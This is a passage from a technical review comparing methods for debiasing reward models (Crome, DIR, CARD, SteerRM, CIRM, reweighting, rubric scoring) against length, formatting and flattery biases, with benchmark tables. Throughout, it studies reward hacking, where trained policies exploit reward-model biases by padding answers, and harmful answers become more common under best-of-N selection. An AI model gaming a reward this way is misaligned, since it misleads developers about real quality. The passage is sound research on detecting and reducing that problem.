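The choice of judge can affect the scores considerably. When Dubois and colleagues had three language models judge AlpacaEval, Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. The ranking of the five models compared was nearly the same each time. This supports using such judges to decide which policy is better, but not to estimate how much better it is.

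GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, avoids the issue because the answers are either right or wrong. The developers report that Crome picked correct solutions more consistently than RRM and the plain model for up to 16 samples. They give the results only in a chart whose axis runs from about 85% to 89%, so the differences are at most a few points. The test shows that Crome is better at recognising correct maths, but it is little evidence of how Crome handles padding or flattery.

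### Harmful answers become more common

The clearest sign of exploitation comes from WildGuardTest, a safety test with harmful and harmless prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The developers again sampled answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT and let each reward model choose:

| N | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% |
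| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

The rate rises with N for all three reward models, so on some prompts they score a harmful answer above a safe one. If their preferences were unrelated to harm, the rate would not change with N. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is harmful. If the policy complies with a harmful request once in 20 attempts, a set of 32 samples contains at least one harmful answer 81% of the time.

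From N = 2 to N = 32, the attack success rate rises by 7.2 points with Crome, 9.2 with RRM and 9.3 with the plain model. The increase with Crome is therefore a little over a fifth smaller than with either of the others. Crome's lead over RRM grows until N = 16, where it is 2.6 points, then shrinks to 2.3 points at N = 32.

Crome also refuses slightly more harmless requests than RRM at most values of N. Its developers put the increase at less than half a point, but at N = 8 it is 0.9 points (7.0% for Crome and 6.1% for RRM). At N = 32, Crome refuses slightly fewer than RRM.

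Crome beat RRM by 12.4 points on RewardBench's safety questions, but the share of selected answers that were harmful differed by only about 2 points. The two tests use different prompts and measure different things, so the gaps need not match. Still, the contrast shows why ranking accuracy is a poor guide to a policy's behaviour.

### The missing reinforcement-learning test

No published experiment appears to train a policy by reinforcement learning against a reward model debiased with synthetic pairs. Crome's developers used only DPO and best-of-N, as did Liu and colleagues, while He and colleagues evaluated their debiased reward models on benchmarks. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning can take a policy much further from its starting point. Best-of-N can only choose among answers sampled from the original policy, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the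 previous ones.

Crome's best results may also not carry over to standard reinforcement learning, which would need the Bradley–Terry version. That version has a smaller lead over RRM on RewardBench, and the developers report no policy results for it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a debiased reward model with at least two starting policies and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. It surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none reported enough to confirm that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. Crome's developers report length and win rates for its DPO policies, but not whether the answers became more flattering, confident or heavily formatted.

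A convincing test would also need long training runs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO against judges with known biases. In most settings, the biased and unbiased rewards diverged only after a certain point in training, when the biased reward kept climbing and the unbiased one stalled or fell. That point varied considerably, and in two settings the rewards never diverged. The researchers suspect that the policy in those settings wrote the favoured kind of answer too rarely to learn the bias before training ended.

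## Other ways to remove the same biases

Crome removes biases by adding training pairs. Other methods change the training loss, edit the finished reward model, or reweight the existing comparisons. Developers can also skip the learned reward model and have a language model score each answer against a rubric. Except for rubric scoring, the tested versions of these methods require someone to name the bias in advance or supply a benchmark that exposes it.

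### Changing the training loss

ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two output heads. Training pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second's not to. Developers then discard the first head. In Crome's DPO test, the ODIN policy wrote much shorter answers than the others but won far less often.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes methods like ODIN for measuring the link between reward and length by the Pearson correlation, which detects only linear relationships. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally common, and a reward model adds a point to the 100-word and 300-word ones, the correlation between length and the bonus is zero, even though length completely determines the bonus.

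CRM, a causal regularisation method from 2025, uses a stricter penalty. It compares whole distributions with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, and aims to keep scores the same when a named factor changes. Li and colleagues warn that this can push groups of answers towards the same scores even when they differ in quality.

Their own method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier receives the difference between the reward model's internal representations of two answers and predicts which answer is longer. The loss is

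L = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × [average of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)],

where Hᵢ is the representation of pair i, bᵢ is its true label ("first longer" or "second longer"), bⱼ is the label of a random pair, and q is the classifier's probability. If the classifier is accurate, the bracket is an upper bound on the information about length in the representation. The score depends only on the representation, so it can't contain more.

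With balanced labels and a classifier that always assigns 90% probability to the true label, the bracket is −0.11 − (−1.20) ≈ 1.10. The bracket is zero if the classifier can only guess. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. The paper prints its debiasing term with the opposite sign, which would make the reward model encode length more clearly. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the text describes minimising the information.

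On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 for a plain reward model and 0.468 for DIR. DIR's correlation was the lowest of the methods tested, but only 12% lower than the plain model's. The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a reward model can apparently learn a length bias even when the preferred answers aren't longer on average. But the averages don't show how often the longer answer was preferred.

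DIR did better against planted biases. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of a dataset's pairs, placing it in the preferred response 70% of the time. When they then added the phrase to wrong answers in the test set, the plain model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while DIR's fell only from 87.2% to 86.2%. But a fixed opening phrase is much easier to isolate than flattery in general.

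For formatting, they planted pairs in which an answer with bold text or a list beat the same answer without that formatting. The plain model then chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, while DIR chose them 51.2% and 52.0% of the time. Format decoupling, an earlier method from Zhang and colleagues, did about as well, at 50.5% and 53.0%. DIR scored 2.5 to 7.3 points higher than format decoupling in three RewardBench categories and 4.2 points lower in the fourth.

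### Learning a representation without the bias

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) separates the biased information from the rest before training the reward model. It assumes that hidden variables generate each text. Some of these depend on a measurable proxy for the bias, such as length, and the others are independent of it. The paper's first theorem shows that a model which reproduces the distribution of the data can recover the independent variables, up to an invertible transformation, if the proxy takes at least two values and has a strong enough effect on the variables that depend on it.

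The CARD method uses a small language model, BERT, to turn each text into two sets of variables, and another, GPT-2, to reconstruct the text from them. A penalty keeps the first set independent of the bias, and the reward model receives only that set.

A second theorem covers biases that nobody has named. It uses several annotators with different tastes and keeps only the variables that all of them use. The theorem assumes that every annotator cares about every real aspect of quality and that no spurious feature appeals to all of them. If all the annotators like long answers, the method treats length as part of quality. Crome's causal model has the same weakness. Ng and colleagues' experiments with text cover only named biases.

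They compared CARD directly with CRM by training on a spurious correlation and weakening or reversing it in the test data. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy over all strengths of the correlation:

| Method | Planted "Yes, you are right." | Colour and size in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

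In the training data, positive reviews mentioned colour and negative reviews mentioned size. CARD's 60% clearly improves on the plain model, but it is still low for deciding whether a review is positive.

Most of that improvement over the plain model's 31% came from the new representation rather than from dropping the biased variables, since a reward model trained on both sets of variables already reached 55%. But dropping the biased set reduced Ng and colleagues' separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. Their main experiments don't test length or formatting.

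### When length and quality go together

A reward model whose choices are independent of length can't be fully accurate if longer answers really are better on average. Suppose the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs. A perfect reward model would choose it 75% of the time, but one whose choices are independent of length would choose it only 50% of the time, so at least a quarter of its choices would be wrong.

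In DIR, the weight λ limits how closely training approaches independence, so the loss in accuracy may be smaller. CARD's definition is stricter because it drops any aspect of quality that varies with the measured length. If complete answers tend to be long, the reward model may lose information about completeness.

Crome's causal model allows length and quality to be correlated, so a perfect reward model would agree with the labels on Crome's ideal pairs no matter how often the longer answer is better. Editing answers has this advantage over penalising correlations, although in practice Crome's rewrites often change length too.

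### Editing a finished reward model

Researchers can also reduce a bias without retraining the reward model. *SteerRM* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features represent something people can recognise, such as the presence of a heading.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, each with a plain-text copy that removed only the markup. They selected the top ten features that were consistently more active in the Markdown version. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero and converts the result back into activations. Such features responded to bold markers, list markers and headings, mostly in the first few layers.

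Averaged over six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. It fell by 5.1 points on the Easy comparisons, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and by 1.0 point where the styles match. In the small test with politeness markers, the same procedure raised the Skywork model's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.0%, about the same as its accuracy without the markers.

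A simpler edit subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. On the Skywork model, this lowered Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 20.8% and raised Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%. The edit therefore replaced a preference for formatting with a strong preference against it. Sun and colleagues attribute the damage to activations mixing formatting with content.

The sparse autoencoder also changes scores even when no feature is removed. In the edited layers, reconstruction alone changed them by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. If both answers' scores change equally, the comparison is unaffected, but any difference between the two changes adds noise to the ranking.

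Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, edits individual neurons instead. They measure five features of each answer: its length and the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold markers, and words shared with the prompt. For each feature, they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with it. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets each of these neurons to its median value. Two answers being compared therefore get the same value from each selected neuron, as if they had the same amount of the feature.

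In the example about autumn leaves, CIRM lowered the wrong answer's score to −3.1250 and the right answer's only to −3.0625, so FsfairX then ranked the right answer first. But after CIRM was tuned on 500 RewardBench items, FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench pairs where the shorter answer is better rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. CIRM edited less than 0.1% of the model's neurons.

### Reweighting the existing comparisons

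In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) keep the original preference pairs but change how much weight each one gets. They choose the weights by estimating how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's performance on RM-Bench. They call this estimate a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a system responds to an outside influence.

Many slightly different settings of a trained model's weights fit the training data about equally well. Wang and colleagues sample such settings by taking training steps with random noise while staying close to the trained model. They record each sampled copy's loss on every training pair and on the benchmark. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to pair z is

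χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ_z − L),

where ℓ_z is a copy's loss on the pair, L is its average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the copies.

Suppose three copies have losses of −0.1, 0 and +0.1 on a pair, relative to their average training loss, and losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the Hard comparisons. The copies that fit the pair better do worse on Hard. The covariance is about −0.0067, so the susceptibility is +0.0067. Extra weight on this pair would favour the copies that fit it, which would raise the Hard loss, so the pair should get less weight. A comparison that a long answer won might behave like this.

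The researchers set a target of higher loss on Easy comparisons and lower loss on Normal and Hard ones, then calculated the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should produce it. They swapped the winner and loser in the roughly 5% of the 74,508 pairs that received a negative weight, then retrained the reward model from scratch. Over five runs, Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the average on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

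The effect varied greatly by subject. In chat, the reward model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard after the change, so style no longer made a difference overall. In code, it scored 73.2% on Easy and 29.4% on Hard, almost the same as before.

The largest side effect was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the reward model should prefer a full answer to a refusal. Accuracy on these requests fell from 92.2% to 75.4%, even with matched styles. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which a short refusal lost to a longer answer, and confirmed this with a further experiment. These pairs look like evidence for a length bias, but the reward model also learns from them when a refusal is unhelpful.

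The weights had little to do with formatting, since their correlation with features such as lists and headings nearly disappeared among pairs of similar length. Reweighting by length alone did far worse than using the calculated weights and ended with higher accuracy on Hard than on Easy. The same weights also reduced the bias in smaller and larger Gemma models and, less strongly, in a Llama model, so developers may not have to repeat the calculation for every reward model.

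### Comparing the effects on RM-Bench

If a reward model adds a bonus for style, its accuracy will be too high on Easy comparisons and too low on Hard ones. Removing the bonus should bring both closer to its accuracy on Normal comparisons, where the styles match. A good method shrinks the gap between Easy and Hard without lowering Normal accuracy.

Shinoda and colleagues also tested two simpler methods that correct only for length. One subtracts 0.001 points from the score for every character. The other, locally weighted regression (LWR), estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. The table shows changes in percentage points:

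| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 | 38.6 | 22.8 |
| LWR | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 | 38.6 | −20.4 |
| CIRM | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | 38.6 | 39.9 |
| SteerRM | Tulu | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 42.2 |
| Reweighting, 3 targets | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | 45.2 | 17.0 |
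| Reweighting, 15 targets | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | 45.2 | 29.4 |

Only the three FsfairX rows compare methods on the same reward model. Among these, the length penalty worked best. LWR overcorrected until the model favoured plain answers, and CIRM left the gap almost unchanged. On GRM, a smaller reward model, CIRM raised Hard accuracy by 1.9 points, while the length penalty raised it by 5.6.

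The length penalty also has about the same effect on FsfairX as SteerRM has on Tulu. Its effect is similar to that of reweighting with separate targets for each subject, which lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Different reward models may respond differently, so this doesn't show that the penalty is as good as the other methods. But it requires no training and only one line of code, so it's a useful baseline for more complicated methods.

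The reweighting results come from less independent tests than the others. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Testing on a benchmark they had not used to choose the weights or settings would show how much of the improvement generalizes.

### Effects on trained policies

Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to label answers for DPO. These are the AlpacaEval results for policies that started from Gemma-2-9B-IT:

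| Reward model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned policy | 48.4% | 40.2% | 1,507 |
| GRM | Plain | 58.8% | 57.2% | 1,779 |
| | Length penalty | 61.5% | 50.0% | 1,400 |
| | CIRM | 59.2% | 56.6% | 1,739 |
| FsfairX | Plain | 55.3% | 58.6% | 1,931 |
| | Length penalty | 61.0% | 54.6% | 1,611 |
| | CIRM | 57.8% | 60.5% | 1,923 |

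The length penalty has the higher length-controlled win rate with both reward models, and CIRM has the higher raw win rate. The same is true for policies that started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Shinoda and colleagues see CIRM's smaller trade-off between the two measures as its main advantage. But CIRM barely shortened the answers, so its raw win rates still benefit from the judge's preference for length. With GRM, the length penalty made answers shorter than the untuned policy's, which suggests the penalty was too strong for that reward model.

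The untuned policy's 1,507 characters also give a more reliable starting point for measuring length growth in Crome's DPO results. From there, using Crome instead of the plain reward model prevented only about 6% of the growth. With FsfairX, the length penalty prevented about three quarters of a much smaller increase. The training procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, but it would have been easy to add the same penalty to the plain reward model in Crome's experiments.

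Li and colleagues tested their method, DIR, in reinforcement learning with PPO, a kind of test that Crome lacks. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the model trained with DIR averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the baseline, and a language-model judge preferred DIR's answers 54.3% of the time. Over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, DIR averaged 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the baseline and 63.9% for ALBM, the best competing method for removing length bias. But about three quarters of DIR's lead over the baseline came from one trivia test, and its lead on the other eight averaged 0.9 points.

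The length penalty did worst in this comparison, at 61.4%. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 83.9% to 76.0%, and on programming from 70.1% to 60.4%. A penalty on every character also discourages useful reasoning steps, and reinforcement learning gives the policy more chances to drop them than one round of DPO does.

### Scoring answers with the rubric itself

Developers can also use an answer's weighted rubric score directly as the reward, as in CARMO, instead of using the rubric to make training pairs. This requires no list of biases and no learned reward model whose training could exaggerate those biases.

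A rubric used as a direct reward can still favor length, because most criteria describe something that an answer should contain. In Crome's rubric for the table about global warming, accuracy, completeness, clarity and format have 90% of the importance weight, and the oracle's improvements for all four made the rejected answer longer. One rubric isn't enough to tell how common this is, but if this one were used as a direct reward, a policy would have far more to gain by adding material than by cutting it.

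Say each criterion asks for one piece of content, and each paragraph has a 20% chance of supplying any given piece. One paragraph then meets 20% of the criteria on average, three meet 49%, and six meet 74%. The policy can raise its reward by writing more paragraphs of the same quality, even with a perfectly accurate judge. Some of the added length may be useful, since the answer does contain more of what the rubric lists. But unless the rubric also deducts points for the extra reading, training will keep rewarding longer answers.

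The judge's own biases also remain. It reads the whole answer, so bold text or a confident tone can still influence its verdict on accuracy. A rubric can even make a judge less accurate on ordinary chat, as the OpenRubrics experiments showed. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that tests on fixed answers can miss a bias that has moved to another feature, and it extends this warning to rubric-based rewards.

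Direct scoring also takes more computation during training. Li and colleagues used 20,000 prompts for PPO. With eight answers per prompt and a separate judgement for each of five criteria, one pass would take 800,000 judgements, more than the 600,000 rewrites Crome makes once for its whole dataset. Scoring all the criteria in one call reduces the computation, but each further pass needs new judgements because the policy writes new answers.

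### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what developers must know or have before they start:

| Method | Needed in advance | Train the reward model again? | Main extra cost | Biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome's pairs | An oracle that writes good rubrics | Yes | About $120 of rewrites, more training data | Length, maths formats, rewording |
| ODIN | Length as the named bias | Yes | A second output head | Length |
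| DIR | A label for each bias on every pair | Yes | A small classifier | Length, a flattering phrase, bold text, lists |
| CARD | A measurable stand-in for the bias | Yes | An encoder and decoder | A flattering phrase, topic words |
| SteerRM | Matched pairs and a sparse autoencoder for the base model | No | 500 pairs, extra computation per score | Markdown, politeness |
| CIRM | Features that a program can count | No | Tuning on 500 labelled items | Length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks, bold text |
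| Reweighting | A benchmark that exposes the bias | Yes | Sampling many copies of the model | Length and Markdown |
| Direct rubric scoring | A rubric for every prompt | No reward model | A judge's verdict on every answer | Depends on the rubric and judge |

Editing a finished reward model is attractive when a developer has found a specific bias and can't afford to retrain the model. It offers little protection against biases nobody has noticed. Crome's and RRM's pairs are meant to cover those biases too, but pairs built against a known bias, like most methods in the table, offer little protection against them.

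Of the methods in this table, only ODIN appears in a published comparison with Crome. Developers could also combine methods, for example by training on Crome's pairs and then subtracting a small length penalty from the scores. An experiment could repeat Crome's DPO test with the plain reward model and with Crome, each with and without the penalty. If the plain model with the penalty matched Crome's length-controlled win rate, the rewrites would be hard to justify as a remedy for length bias, though they might still be worth using for their effect on accuracy and safety.
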